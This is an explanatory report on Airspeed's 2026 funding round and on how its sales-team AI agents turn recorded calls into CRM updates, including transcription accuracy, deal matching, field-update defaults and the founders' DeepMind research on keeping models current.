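# Airspeed's $20 million funding round and its AI agents for sales teams

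## The company, its founders and the June 2026 funding round

Airspeed, a software company with offices in London and New York, sells AI agents to sales departments. An agent here is a language model that receives a task, data and tools, and works through several steps to finish the task. Airspeed's agents read a business's calls, emails and support tickets with customers, then do some of the follow-up work, such as updating a customer record or writing an email. Adam Liska, the chief executive, and Devang Agrawal, the chief technology officer, founded the company in 2022 after leaving the AI laboratory DeepMind. It was called Glyphic until May 2026.

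On 4 June 2026 the company announced that it had raised $20 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital, raised once it has a product and customers. The London venture firm DN Capital led the round. The other investors were Vi Partners of Switzerland, Framework Venture Partners of Toronto and Atlassian Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Atlassian. According to UKTN's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raise £14.9m for Airspeed*, the money will pay for technology, hiring and a bigger presence in the United States. In a June 2026 podcast interview, GTMnow's *From DeepMind to 200 Customers in 20 Countries*, Liska said the United States had already been the company's main market since about its third month.

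Airspeed is small for a company with customers in 20 countries. Built In NYC's *Airspeed* page lists 30 employees and describes the typical customer as a mid-sized business that sells to other businesses. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Airspeed raises USD $20 million in Series A funding*, based on the company's figures, that the staff had doubled within a year.

### What a sales team does, and why its records go stale

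Selling software to a business can take months. A salesperson, or rep, researches a potential buyer and arranges a call with someone there. If there is interest, more calls follow. The rep finds out what problem the buyer has, demonstrates the product, helps write a business case that the buyer's staff can take to their finance department, and negotiates a price. The rep then sees the contract through the buyer's lawyers and purchasing office, which salespeople call the paper process. The sale depends heavily on a "champion", an employee of the buyer who wants the purchase and argues for it when the rep is not in the room, and on whoever controls the budget, who may never have joined a call. After the contract is signed, the rep hands the customer to a customer success team, whose job is to keep it. All this work, together with marketing, is called go-to-market, or GTM. In *Why we invested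 in Airspeed*, Olivier Laplace (2026), a managing partner at Vi Partners, uses the term "revenue organization" for the people who do it, namely sales teams, customer success teams and the executives above them.

All of these people work from one database, the customer relationship management system, or CRM. Salesforce and HubSpot sell the best-known ones. The CRM holds a record, called a deal, for each possible sale. The record includes the people involved, the sale's stage, amount and expected closing date, and notes on past conversations. Managers build their forecasts from these fields, so a $50,000 deal that a rep has entered as closing in June stays in the June forecast until somebody changes the entry.

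Usually only the rep can update a CRM record properly, because the rep was on the call. This is a weakness because the facts that matter come up in speech, in somebody's inbox or in a support ticket, and they reach the CRM only if a busy person types them in afterwards. The rep's entries also mix judgement with fact. A deal marked "negotiation" may be one that the rep only hopes has reached that stage. The founders have complained about this since their first funding announcement, in which Glyphic AI (2023) blamed "subjective and incomplete information" in CRM systems for sales teams' trouble in making decisions from data.

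By 2026 Liska had a more pointed version of the complaint, which he described to GTMnow. In it, a rep ends a call with "I'll follow up on that", goes into several more calls, and adds the follow-up to a to-do list but deals with email instead. Three days later the buyer no longer feels any urgency. The deal still looks active in the CRM, so the manager, partly guessing, includes it in the forecast, which the chief revenue officer then has to explain to the board. Liska calls the difference between knowing what to do and doing it the "execution gap".

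Liska's story is a good one, but he sells the remedy. He did not say how many deals are lost this way, and GTMnow, which belongs to a venture firm, did not press him for a number. The story also combines two different problems. Sometimes nobody writes down what happened, which software can fix by transcribing the call and copying the facts into the CRM. Other times the rep does not keep a promise, and a better record of it would not help. Glyphic began with the first problem, but the company now advertises itself mainly on the second.

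### From DeepMind to Glyphic

Liska has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences and worked at Spotify and Facebook, and Agrawal studied engineering at Cambridge on a scholarship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind duo raise $20 million to close the gap*. The 2023 announcement also lists Apple among the founders' former employers. Agrawal presumably worked there, since accounts of Liska's career don't mention it. The founders' DeepMind background features in nearly every pitch for the company, but sources differ on their job title there. Airspeed calls them research scientists in its press releases, while its lead investor, DN Capital, calls them research engineers in *Backing airspeed*. The two jobs overlap at AI laboratories, and the product doesn't depend on the difference.

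Agrawal joined DeepMind during the pandemic and lived near Liska. The office was closed, so they met elsewhere to talk about projects and found that they both wanted to build and sell products. Their work on the language models that preceded Google's Gemini covered scaling up training and how a model can use outside data and stay up to date. The second problem is also central to Airspeed's product. Liska told GTMnow that people inside Google were then very unsure whether such models would go into production, and that he and Agrawal concluded they had to leave to move fast. They left in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and set up in a small WeWork office in London.

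The founders raised their first money the next year in a pre-seed round, the earliest kind of outside investment. The company's announcement of 14 June 2023 gives the amount as $5.5 million, as does *Glyphic AI Raises $5.5m to Build AI Copilot*, on the site of the lead investor, Point72 Ventures. EU-Startups (2023) reported "over €5 million", which The Next Web repeated in 2026. The euro figure is almost certainly the same money converted, since the database entry in Tech.eu's *AI copilot for sales teams to give insights to customer interactions* lists €5.1 million, about what $5.5 million was worth that month. As late as September 2026, that entry still showed the 2023 round as the company's only one. The Creator Fund and Dhyan Ventures also invested, as did Mehdi Ghissassi, then head of product at Google DeepMind, and Rushin Shah, then a director on Google's chatbot Bard.

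They were funding a "copilot", software that analyses customer conversations and advises the people who hold them. When Liska spoke to London TechWatch after the round, the product was still in closed beta, with a waiting list, and he hoped to admit everybody on it within six months. He described sales technology as a mess and wanted Glyphic to become a "consolidation layer", so that a rep would no longer have to use more than ten separate tools in a day. The company trained its own language models at first, because the ones it could rent could not take in enough text at once. It has since rebuilt the product several times so that it can switch to whichever outside model does a given job best.

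Liska found early customers by going to conferences and talking to sales managers about their data, which he says was the company's "first wedge" into most conversations. One of its first larger deals, with the pricing software company Pricefx, began when he sat down at a random lunch table on the last day of a conference in Nashville. About six months after the company got its first paying customer, he reviewed its deals and found that roughly 70% had come from events. Although Airspeed sells automation to salespeople, its reliance on in-person selling fits Liska's view that software should take over the paperwork around selling and leave the selling to people.

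### A new name and a "system of action"

Glyphic changed its name to Airspeed on 20 May 2026. Lexicon Branding, the agency that worked on the new name, said the old one came from "hieroglyphic" and reflected the company's early interest in language. The new name refers to an aircraft's speed relative to the air around it and is meant to suggest getting things done quickly. Liska told GTMnow that another reason for the change was that he sat near his sales staff and heard them spelling out the old name to strangers on the phone day after day.

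Alongside the renaming, Liska said in Airspeed's release that every revenue team already has a system of record and a system of intelligence but lacks a system of action. A system of record, such as a CRM, logs what happened. A system of intelligence interprets that record through call summaries, dashboards and warnings that a deal is in trouble. A system of action carries out the next piece of work. DN Capital describes the three as successive waves of enterprise software, using "insight" in place of "intelligence".

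One of Liska's examples shows how the three differ. In past deals, the buyer's chief financial officer (CFO) stepped in late and blocked the purchase. A rep now has a similar deal and has never spoken to the CFO. The CRM shows the deal's stage and its contacts, who don't include the CFO. A system of intelligence compares this deal with the earlier ones and raises a warning. A system of action would also request a meeting with the CFO, or at least draft the email.

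But as Liska described it to GTMnow, Airspeed only suggests that the rep involve the finance chief, which is intelligence by his own definitions. The release announcing the new name has the same problem. It lists four things the agents do: update CRM records, flag deal risks, generate follow-ups and coach reps. Only the first is plainly a finished action. Flags and coaching are advice, and so is a follow-up email until a person or a program sends it. DN Capital writes that follow-ups "are drafted". The distinction is real, but it separates only part of Airspeed's product from older tools.

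The three layers also depend on one another more than the slogan suggests. An agent that acts on a stale CRM record will do the wrong thing faster, with no rep there to notice that the buyer has since said something different. Agrawal said in a statement carried by BusinessCloud that Airspeed's agents "act on the live deal, not a stale snapshot of it". If so, the facts of a call have to be recorded correctly before it is worth having agents act on them.

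Little besides the name changed on 20 May. The company told customers that the product, team and roadmap were the same as before, and Airspeed (2026) promised on its help pages that contracts and prices would stay as agreed. The new name reflected the product's earlier shift from advising towards acting.

The company description in the renaming release listed DN Capital, Framework Venture Partners, Vi Partners and Atlassian Ventures among Airspeed's investors and put its total funding at more than $25 million. The only earlier round on record raised $5.5 million in 2023, which brings the total to $25.5 million with the new $20 million. The new investors had therefore almost certainly committed their money by 20 May, before the round was announced on 4 June. Lexicon Branding dates the round to the May launch and adds Point72 Ventures and the Creator Fund to the participants. It probably copied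 a list of all Airspeed's investors to date, since the June announcements name only the four new firms.

### What the investors say they bought

DN Capital met the founders through GetAccept, a portfolio company that was an early Airspeed customer. According to The Next Web, Agrawal says the relationship began at a customer event in Stockholm, where the investor could see customers' enthusiasm firsthand. The firm says it already had a good impression and was convinced by reports from its portfolio companies that they loved the product, that "churn was zero" (none had cancelled), and that one user had threatened to quit if anybody took Airspeed away. These reports are better evidence than a pitch deck because they come from people who use the software at work, but they are still a friendly sample chosen by a shared investor. The churn figure seems to cover only those companies, not all of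 Airspeed's customers.

DN Capital's larger bet is on what it calls the "commercial brain", a structured account of how a company's customers behave that sales, product and marketing staff can all use. DN Capital thinks the memory built up from every interaction makes such a system hard for a competitor to displace. This is plausible, since a customer that leaves after three years would presumably lose much of the context its agents had used. But the argument assumes that the memory stays accurate as it grows, which DN Capital itself counts among the research problems that have to be solved first.

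Laplace, who led Vi Partners' investment, singles out the coaching features, which analyze what the best salespeople do differently and turn it into guidance for the rest. He says the founders' "customer empathy" convinced the firm most, and cites praise from customers he does not name. Airspeed was the first investment from a new fund with a target of 150 million Swiss francs. Vi Partners (2026) was still raising money for the fund when it announced the deal, so it had its own reasons to sound enthusiastic.

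Atlassian is the investor with a product interest in Airspeed's field. It makes Jira and Confluence, which teams use to track projects and share documents, and it is building agents for that work. In May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian opens Teamwork Graph and pushes Rovo into agentic execution*, it extended its assistant Rovo to plan and carry out multistep tasks, and gave outside agents access to a store of more than 150 billion connections between people, projects and documents. Georgia Zhang, the head of Atlassian Ventures, said that Airspeed was bringing "the same paradigm to the revenue stack". The Next Web takes the investment as a hint that Atlassian sees sales work as adjacent to its own plans. That is a guess, and the likely size of the investment adds little support, since Atlassian Ventures normally puts $1 million to $5 million into young companies, which would be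 5% to 25% of this round.

Two former partners at BDC, Canada's state-owned development bank, started Framework Venture Partners. BDC's *Framework Ventures* page describes a fund that concentrates on Canada and has a strategy centered on financial technology and AI. Airspeed fits that strategy but not the geographic focus. Mitchell's report quotes someone from each of the other three investors but nobody from Framework, so the fund's reason for investing across the Atlantic is unclear.

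## From a recorded sales call to an updated customer record

Airspeed turns a sales call into CRM data in five steps. It records the call, transcribes it, runs prompts over the transcript to extract facts, identifies the deal the call belongs to, and copies the facts into that deal's record (known as write-back). An error at any step carries into the later ones, and can reach an agent if the processed call triggers one.

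In an invented example, Priya, a rep at a company that sells invoice-approval software, has a Zoom meeting on 9 June 2026 with Harrow Foods, a wholesaler. She has dealt with Marta, who runs Harrow's accounts department, before, but Tom, from IT, is a new contact. Marta says that her budget has fallen from $50,000 to $38,000 and that the CFO now has to approve the purchase; previously, a department head's signature was enough. Harrow has given up on building its own tool but is considering an outsourcing firm. Two suppliers have stopped deliveries because Harrow pays late. Marta adds that the Canadian branch might want the software too, and Priya promises a revised quote by Friday.

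### Recording the call

Priya doesn't have to start the recording. According to Glyphic's *Calendar Integration*, a help page from the month before the company changed its name, the software reads a rep's Google or Outlook calendar and sends a notetaker, the Copilot, to meetings with people from outside the rep's company. It skips internal meetings unless somebody turns on recording for them. Reps can also limit recording to meetings they have accepted or are hosting. Administrators can lock these settings for everybody, but a rep can still override them for a single meeting by clicking a colored dot next to it, according to Airspeed's *The Schedule Page*.

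The Copilot joins calls on Zoom, Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Webex, where other participants can see it in the attendee list. Companies that already record calls with Gong, a larger rival, or with Zoom's cloud service can import those recordings instead. Glyphic also released a phone app that records in-person meetings at site visits, dinners and conferences.

Airspeed misses conversations outside these channels. If Marta rings Priya's mobile the next day to say that the CFO has refused, Airspeed has no recording to process, so Priya has to update the deal by hand. She also has to do this when a participant doesn't consent to being recorded.

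The software also takes participants' email addresses from the calendar invitation, because Zoom and other services don't always provide them. It later uses those addresses to determine which deal the data is added to.

### Turning speech into text

Researchers measure transcription accuracy by word error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* defines this as the number of substituted, inserted and missing words divided by the number of words in a transcript that a person has checked. Suppose Marta says, "Our budget has gone down to thirty eight thousand dollars." If the software drops the word "eight", it makes one error in ten words, a rate of 10%, and understates the budget by $8,000. Dropping "has" instead would give the same error rate without changing the meaning.

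The best transcription systems now get about one word in 20 wrong on clear speech. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on earnings calls and measured error rates of 4.1% for ElevenLabs's Scribe v2, 4.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.9% for Nvidia's Parakeet. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems, and as of March 2026 the best average error rates were 5.4% on short clips and 7.3% on longer recordings. Some published rates are higher because they count errors in capitalization and punctuation. In *Earnings25* (2026), a test on 498 hours of earnings calls, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 14.4%, or 8.6% when those errors were ignored.

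Ordinary meetings are much harder to transcribe than earnings calls, where much of the speech is prepared and people mostly take turns. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested speech systems on 129 office meetings, each recorded by a single device in the room, with about 30% of the speech overlapping. Scribe v2 got 30.4% of words wrong, compared with 4.1% on earnings calls, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe got 39.3% wrong. Most of the increase probably reflects real mistakes, but part of it comes from the scoring, because when two people talk at once, their words can be written down in more than one valid order.

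The error rates rose again when the systems also had to attribute the words to the right speaker. They ranged from 34% to 55% for the five outside commercial systems, and from 36% to 61% when each system also had to recognize the same person from one meeting to the next. The researchers work for Foyer, whose own product beat those five on the last measure, so they had a reason to choose a test on which the others would do poorly. Their argument for tracking speakers still holds, because a misattributed word can attach a commitment to the wrong person, whereas a missing word leaves a gap in the record. If Priya asks, "So you still have fifty thousand?" and the transcript gives the line to Marta, the transcript contains a confirmation that the customer never gave.

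Priya's Zoom call should be transcribed far more accurately than those office meetings, because each participant probably has a microphone close by and the platform can usually detect which one is active. A dinner recorded on a phone in the middle of the table is much closer to Foyer's test. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk is 9,000 words, so a 4% error rate means 360 wrong words and a 30% rate means 2,700. Most of the errors would be harmless, but names and figures are easy to get wrong and matter most in a CRM.

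Administrators can reduce transcription errors in Airspeed by adding unusual terms to a list that the speech recognizer should favor. Airspeed's *Transcription Vocabulary* gives the example of a product called Synapse, which a general speech model might write down as "send a piece". The mistake then spreads to summaries, search results and answers about the account. The software also uses the participants' names, the customer's company name and a description of the seller's product, so those don't need to go on the list. Entries can't contain digits, so administrators have to enter a product called "ACMEv2" as "ACME". Adding a term improves transcripts of later calls but doesn't correct old ones.

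### Extracting facts with prompts

The transcript then goes to a language model with a set of questions. Airspeed calls each question, with its settings, a Custom Insight. According to Airspeed's *Custom Insights*, an administrator writes the prompt that extracts the answer and can choose a CRM field to store it in. The administrator can also restrict the insight to certain users, teams or kinds of call, and have the answers posted to a Slack channel. Airspeed's *Inspiration for Custom Insights* lists questions such as which rival products the customer is assessing, what next steps the two sides agreed on, and what price, if any, the customer has agreed to.

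A prompt's wording matters because a database field needs a particular kind of answer. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a paper on language models for customer support, includes two prompts of the kind such a system needs. In one, the model must list work tasks "still not done at the end of the conversation", which should exclude anything the speakers finished during the call. In the other, the model must answer with only one outcome from a fixed list of 30, such as a cancellation or a scheduled appointment, or with "Other" if none applies. This second kind of prompt suits a picklist, a CRM field that accepts only one of a few preset values.

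Priya's promise of a revised quote should become a task on Airspeed's page for the call. If her company has turned on task syncing, the task also appears in HubSpot with Priya as its owner. This deals with part of Liska's complaint about forgotten follow-ups, though Priya still has to prepare the quote.

Many sales teams also want the model to fill in a qualification framework, a checklist for judging whether a deal is real. BANT is a short one that covers budget, authority, need and timing. MEDDPICC is longer and covers metrics, economic buyer, decision criteria, decision process, paper process, identified pain, champion and competition. In Siemens' *How to use AI to expose the gaps in your MEDDPICC qualification*, Benedict Russell, who manages partner sales programs there, argues that a completed checklist can give false confidence. He wants AI to sort each entry into confirmed customer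 evidence, reasonable inference or unsupported seller assumption. The table below uses his tests for metrics, economic buyer, decision process and champion, and the usual meanings of the other four items.

| Item | What the model has to find | What Priya's call contains |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | A figure for the problem or the benefit that comes from the customer | Nothing; Marta gives no figure for the late payments |
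| Economic buyer | The person who controls the budget, with signs that this person has taken part in the decision | The CFO, by title only; no sign of involvement yet |
| Decision criteria | The requirements by which the customer will choose | Nothing explicit |
| Decision process | The steps and people involved, confirmed by the customer | The CFO has to approve |
| Paper process | The legal and purchasing steps before signature | Nothing |
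| Identified pain | The problem and its consequences | Late payments; two suppliers have stopped deliveries |
| Champion | Somebody at the customer who has actively argued for the purchase or opened doors | Marta is helpful, but that proves little |
| Competition | The alternatives, including building a tool or doing nothing | An outsourcing firm; the in-house tool is out |

A good extraction would therefore leave three of the eight items empty and mark the economic buyer and champion as uncertain. But a model that has to fill all eight can easily label Marta the champion because she was friendly, and a rep who wants the deal to look healthy has little reason to object. The champion is also the hardest item to identify from recordings, because champions do most of their arguing in meetings that the rep doesn't attend and Airspeed therefore doesn't record. The best evidence would be indirect,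 such as Marta bringing the CFO to the next call.

Even simple facts can be hard to extract from speech, because people say them in many ways ("nine double one oh one" for a ZIP code) and often correct themselves halfway through. *LingVarBench* (Mohammadi, Paldhe and Chhabra, 2025) tested whether three language models could extract ZIP codes, names and dates of birth from real phone calls with patients, using human-reviewed answers. It compared a basic prompt, a prompt that people had improved by studying errors in real calls, and prompts that a program had optimized on invented conversations.

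| Prompt | ZIP code | Name | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 89% | 48–79% | 73–77% |
| Improved by people | 89–90% | 79–83% | 80–83% |
| Optimized by a program | 89–95% | 85–90% | 79–81% |

The ranges cover GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all old by late 2026, so today's models would probably do better. Some of the apparent errors came from flaws in the reference answers, so no model could have reached 100%. The wording of the prompt will probably still matter after these scores are out of date. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, changing only the prompt raised accuracy on names from 48% to 90%. In Airspeed, the customer's administrator writes the prompts for Custom Insights, so two companies can buy the same product and get data of very different quality.

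A ZIP code is also easier to get right than most sales facts, because the caller has just asked for it and there is one right answer. Nobody on Priya's call asks who the economic buyer is, so the model has to infer it from a remark about approval. Small error rates also add up over a checklist. If a model got each of eight items right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right on only 43% of calls.

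### Choosing the deal

Extracted facts are of little use until the software knows where to put them. Harrow Foods has a contact record for Marta in HubSpot, and three deals list her as a contact:

- **Main rollout.** Priya opened this deal in March, and it is still open.
- **Pilot.** Priya opened this one in January and marks it as won on the afternoon of the call.
- **Canada.** Priya creates this deal on 15 June, six days after Marta mentioned the branch.

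Airspeed's *HubSpot integration* sets out the matching rule:

1. Airspeed takes the email addresses of the outside participants and looks for HubSpot contacts with those addresses.
2. It looks for deals associated with those contacts. If it finds none, it widens the search to every deal associated with the participants' company.
3. It picks one of these deals by timing. Top priority goes to a deal that existed before the call and is still open. Next comes a deal that existed before the call but closed on the same day, and last a deal that somebody created within two weeks after the call.

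Marta's address leads to her contact record and then to her deals, so Airspeed never needs the wider search. It links the call to the main rollout because that deal is open and was created before the call. Without that deal, it would choose the pilot. It would choose the Canada deal only if neither of the others qualified. It would also have to check again later, because the Canada deal doesn't exist when the software first processes the call. Giving new deals low priority makes sense for first meetings, when a rep often waits to see how a conversation goes before opening a deal.

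The rule gives the right answer here, but it depends on who attended and when, not on what they said. If Priya and Marta had spent the whole hour on Canada, the main rollout would still have received the data, including the Canadian budget. The published rule also has no tiebreaker for two open deals that predate the call, which must be common in large accounts. And Airspeed searches the company's deals only if the contacts have no deals at all. Suppose Marta's one deal had closed last year and the new deal listed only her boss. Under a literal reading of the rule, Airspeed would find the old deal and stop searching. Since that deal meets none of the timing conditions, the call wouldn't be linked to any deal.

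For Salesforce, the other CRM that Airspeed supports, the rule uses slightly better information. According to Airspeed's *Salesforce integration*, the software favors deals in which a participant is the "Primary Contact", a label that a salesperson has usually set on purpose. The timing priorities are the same.

Revenue.io, another company that records sales calls, is more cautious. Its help page *automatically associate opportunities to conversations* lists several rules administrators can choose from, and by default the software does not link calls to deals automatically. An administrator can set it to link a call only if there is exactly one possible deal, or to choose the open deal with the most recent activity. Requiring a single possible deal leaves more calls unlinked but puts fewer facts in the wrong record. That seems better for a company whose customers often have several deals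 open, since a missing fact is easier to notice than a plausible but misplaced one.

Airspeed's *Task Sync* explains that a task from a call without any match stays in Airspeed and never reaches the CRM. A rep who works from the HubSpot task list wouldn't see it.

### Writing to the CRM

An administrator decides what Airspeed may write to the CRM. Airspeed's *CRM Preferences* lists separate switches for notes, tasks, meeting records, Custom Insights and new contacts. With all of them on, Airspeed adds a summary of Priya's call to HubSpot as a note, logs the meeting, creates the task about the quote and updates the fields. It also creates a contact for Tom, who wasn't in HubSpot, and attaches him to Harrow Foods. In Salesforce, he would become a lead, an unqualified prospect, if his company had no record there. Each user can stop their own tasks from syncing, but only the administrator can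 change the other switches. The administrator can also limit Airspeed to certain deal pipelines, for example to exclude the renewals team's deals.

Airspeed fills in empty fields. If a field already holds a value, the default depends on the type of field. Airspeed appends new information to a text field, along with the date of the call, and leaves picklists and numbers unchanged. In a multipicklist, which can hold several preset values, it adds new values and keeps the old ones. The table shows how these defaults affect four fields in the main rollout deal.

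| Field and type | Before the call | What Marta said | After the default update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain (text) | Invoices take 11 days to approve | Two suppliers have stopped deliveries | The old text, plus the new fact with the date 9 June |
| Approver (picklist) | Department head | The CFO | Department head |
| Budget (number) | $50,000 | $38,000 | $50,000 |
| Alternatives (multipicklist) | In-house tool | In-house tool dropped; outsourcing firm under consideration | In-house tool, outsourcing firm |

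Only the text field is right. The budget is $12,000 too high, the approver is the wrong person, and the list of alternatives still includes a plan that Harrow has dropped. These errors occur even if Airspeed has transcribed and extracted everything perfectly. The summary in the new HubSpot note may well include the smaller budget, and Airspeed's own page for Harrow Foods should show $38,000 as the current budget. But the forecast uses the HubSpot budget field, which is still $50,000. Because Airspeed updated the record minutes after the call, people are more likely to trust it than if it had last been updated in March.

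The defaults are still defensible. Numbers and picklists feed forecasts and reports, so a mistake there does more harm than one in a text field, and a person may have entered the existing value with care. The defaults work well for facts that rarely change, such as which CRM system a prospect uses, but poorly for budgets and approvers, because a manager needs to know when either changes.

Administrators can set each Custom Insight to overwrite the old value, append to it or leave the update to a person. Overwriting would put the right budget in Priya's deal, but it could also replace a correct figure with a wrong one, for instance if Priya said that companies of Harrow's size usually spend $80,000 and the model recorded that as Marta's budget. Storing the budget as text would keep both amounts with their dates, but HubSpot couldn't add up text in a forecast. Manual updates are safest for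 the few fields that drive the forecast, though they bring back some of the work that Airspeed promises to remove.

These settings determine how much a rep can correct before the data reaches the CRM. In its onboarding guide, Airspeed tells reps to check the suggested field updates and "edit anything inaccurate before syncing". But when the Custom Insights switch is on, the values go to the CRM automatically after the call, and Airspeed advertises updates within minutes. GetApp's *Airspeed Price, Reviews & Ratings*, a directory listing with no user reviews, puts the processing time at under five minutes. A rep who goes straight into another meeting can't review anything that quickly. With automatic sync on, reps will usually check the values after they are in the CRM, if they check them at all.

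Corrections made in Airspeed also may not reach the CRM. If Priya fixes a wrong speaker label, Airspeed regenerates the call's summary and coaching scorecard, but the onboarding guide contains no guarantee that it will update the CRM fields again. Edits to a task in Airspeed don't change the copy in the CRM. So Priya may have to make the same correction in both places, which requires knowing that the CRM has its own copy.

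Airspeed's *Tracked Fields* describes a feature that can at least expose the stale budget. Each time Airspeed processes a call, the feature copies chosen CRM values and shows them beside the facts from the conversation, without writing anything back to the CRM. If an administrator had chosen to track the budget field before 9 June, Priya's manager could see $50,000 from HubSpot next to $38,000 from Marta, but would have to open the call to do so.

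## How an agent gets current facts about a deal

UKTN quoted Agrawal as promising that Airspeed's agents act on "the live deal, not a stale snapshot of it". This addresses a basic limit of language models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. The parameters then stop changing, so a model whose training ended in January 2026 contains nothing about Priya's call with Harrow Foods on 9 June. A model trained later wouldn't either, because the recording is private. If somebody asks either model for Harrow's budget, it can only decline to answer or guess.

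Developers can get new facts to a model in three ways. They can train it further or retrain it from scratch, which puts the facts into its parameters. Training takes time and computing power, and a sales team would need it after every call. They can also use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents or records and gives them to the model along with the question. If they know in advance which fact the model will need, they can have software write it into the prompt.

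Airspeed's agents get facts about a deal from their prompts and through retrieval. When a deal changes stage and this starts an agent, Airspeed can insert the deal's ID and new stage into the prompt. The agent can search calls, CRM fields and account history for other facts.

### The founders' research at DeepMind

Liska and Agrawal studied the problem of models going out of date before they had a product. They co-wrote two DeepMind papers on it, each with 14 authors. Both papers spell Liska's name Liška.

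Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how quickly a model goes out of date. They trained a 287-million-parameter model on text from before October 2017, then tested it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained an identical model on the same amount of text, including some from the test period. They repeated the experiment with news articles from 2007 onwards, a larger news collection going back to 1969, and abstracts of scientific papers. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

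The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on the smaller news collection, 8% higher on the abstracts and 16% higher on the larger news collection (21.3 against 18.4). The gap widened as the test documents got newer. In the smaller news collection, predictions of names and numbers deteriorated fastest, a problem for sales because these are much of what a manager wants to know. A model 60% larger became outdated at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller model with recent training text outperformed it.

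The same paper contains early evidence for putting facts in the prompt. The researchers gave two models news articles from 2009 and 10,000 questions about them. One model's training text ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009, but both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The older model could copy the answer from the article, so its outdated knowledge didn't matter. The researchers also trained a model continually on new articles. Its perplexity on newly common words, such as "Novichok", fell from 110 to 66 (lower is better), but it lost some of what it had learned about the past.

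Liška, Kočiský and colleagues compared the remedies directly in *StreamingQA* (2022). The founders had left DeepMind by then, and the paper lists their affiliation as "Glyphic AI, work done at DeepMind". The dataset contains about 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020 and 36,000 test questions, each with a date on which someone might have asked it. People wrote nearly 9,000 of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest. About half of all the questions concern news from the month before the question's date.

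The researchers added the articles from 2020 to a search index and tested whether the system could answer questions about them. In some versions they also trained the model further on each month's articles, or retrained it from scratch. Adding articles to the index produced most of the improvement, with almost no forgetting. Updating the model as well usually helped a little more, especially for names often in the news, because the search had trouble picking the right article from so many. Airspeed could have the same trouble picking the right call when a customer has dozens of recordings.

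The search improved when the researchers put the date at the start of every article and question. The typical gap between the dates of the article it found and the right one fell from 1,101 days to 41 for recent questions. The right passage was among the top 20 results 57% of the time, up from 43%.

The paper left for future work the problem of what to do when a fact has changed and the index holds both versions, giving the number of seasons of *Game of Thrones* as an example. This problem matters a lot in sales. In Priya's case, Harrow's budget was $50,000 in earlier records but $38,000 on the latest call. A search for the budget can find both figures, and the agent has to work out that $38,000 is the current one. In a preliminary comparison, Liška and colleagues found that their systems generally did worse on questions whose answers might change.

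Later work found that putting facts in the prompt works less well when the prompt is long. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five newer models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. The 2009 news questions were an easier case because each could be answered from a short article.

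The DeepMind papers show that the founders understood the problem early, and Airspeed's design fits the papers' main lesson, which is to keep new facts in a searchable store. Any competitor can read the same papers. They don't show that Airspeed's own retrieval works well, because the experiments used questions about news and models that are tiny by 2026 standards, and Airspeed now runs on other companies' models. DN Capital says the founders also worked at DeepMind on "understanding long conversations with high fidelity". They may have, but neither paper is about conversations.

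### What the agents can read

An agent can retrieve only what Airspeed has stored or can reach. Airspeed's *Getting Started with Agents*, a help page dated 20 May 2026, lists the available data at four levels: one call, one deal, one customer company, and the whole organization (everything the seller has in Airspeed). The table below summarizes that list. "Not yet" marks data that Airspeed was still working to add.

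| Data or function | Call | Deal | Company | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, summaries, Custom Insights and qualification notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CRM deal fields, including stage, amount and closing date | No | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| CRM company fields | No | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| CRM contact fields, such as job title | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| History of the relationship | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
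| Analysis across deals or accounts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scheduled or triggered runs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Web search | No | No | No | One-off runs only |

In May, then, a company-level question about Harrow Foods could draw on every call with Harrow but not on the stage or amount of its deals. By July, Airspeed listed deal stages and amounts among the data that agents can use, so it may have closed that gap, though it didn't specify which levels have this data. The gaps matter less for agents that run automatically, which work at organization level, but that level also has the most material to search.

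The list has no row for emails or support tickets, though the funding announcement said the agents work across both. According to Airspeed's *Email Integration*, each user connects their own mailbox, and permission to read it is off by default. Airspeed describes those emails as context for Ask Airspeed, its chat assistant, and doesn't mention agents. Airspeed says it can also read emails that a company logs in HubSpot or Salesforce, except those logged through Salesforce's Einstein Activity Capture. It can get tickets through a read-only connection to the support tool Pylon. Airspeed's *Agent Connections* advises users to name the tool in the prompt if an agent fails to use it.

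Agrawal's claim is harder to support for CRM data. According to the May guide, agents get this data through tracked fields, which copy chosen CRM values whenever Airspeed processes a call. The copy, which Airspeed calls a "snapshot", doesn't change when the CRM is later updated, and calls that Airspeed processed before an administrator chose a field never get a copy of its value.

Suppose Priya notices the old budget on 11 June and corrects it to $38,000 in HubSpot. The latest tracked value, from 9 June, is still $50,000, and Airspeed won't add a newer one until it processes another call with Harrow, perhaps weeks later. Until then, an agent would find the right budget in the transcript and the wrong one in the data it treats as the CRM.

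Airspeed probably gets some fields more directly. An agent that starts when a deal changes stage receives the new stage in its prompt, so Airspeed must learn about the change without waiting for a call. But when such an agent fails to start, Airspeed tells users to check whether "the CRM field sync is up to date", which suggests that it works from a copy here too. Its call data is fresher. DN Capital says Airspeed processes a conversation within 60 seconds of its end. "Live" is therefore a fair description of the call data, but it somewhat overstates how current the CRM data is.

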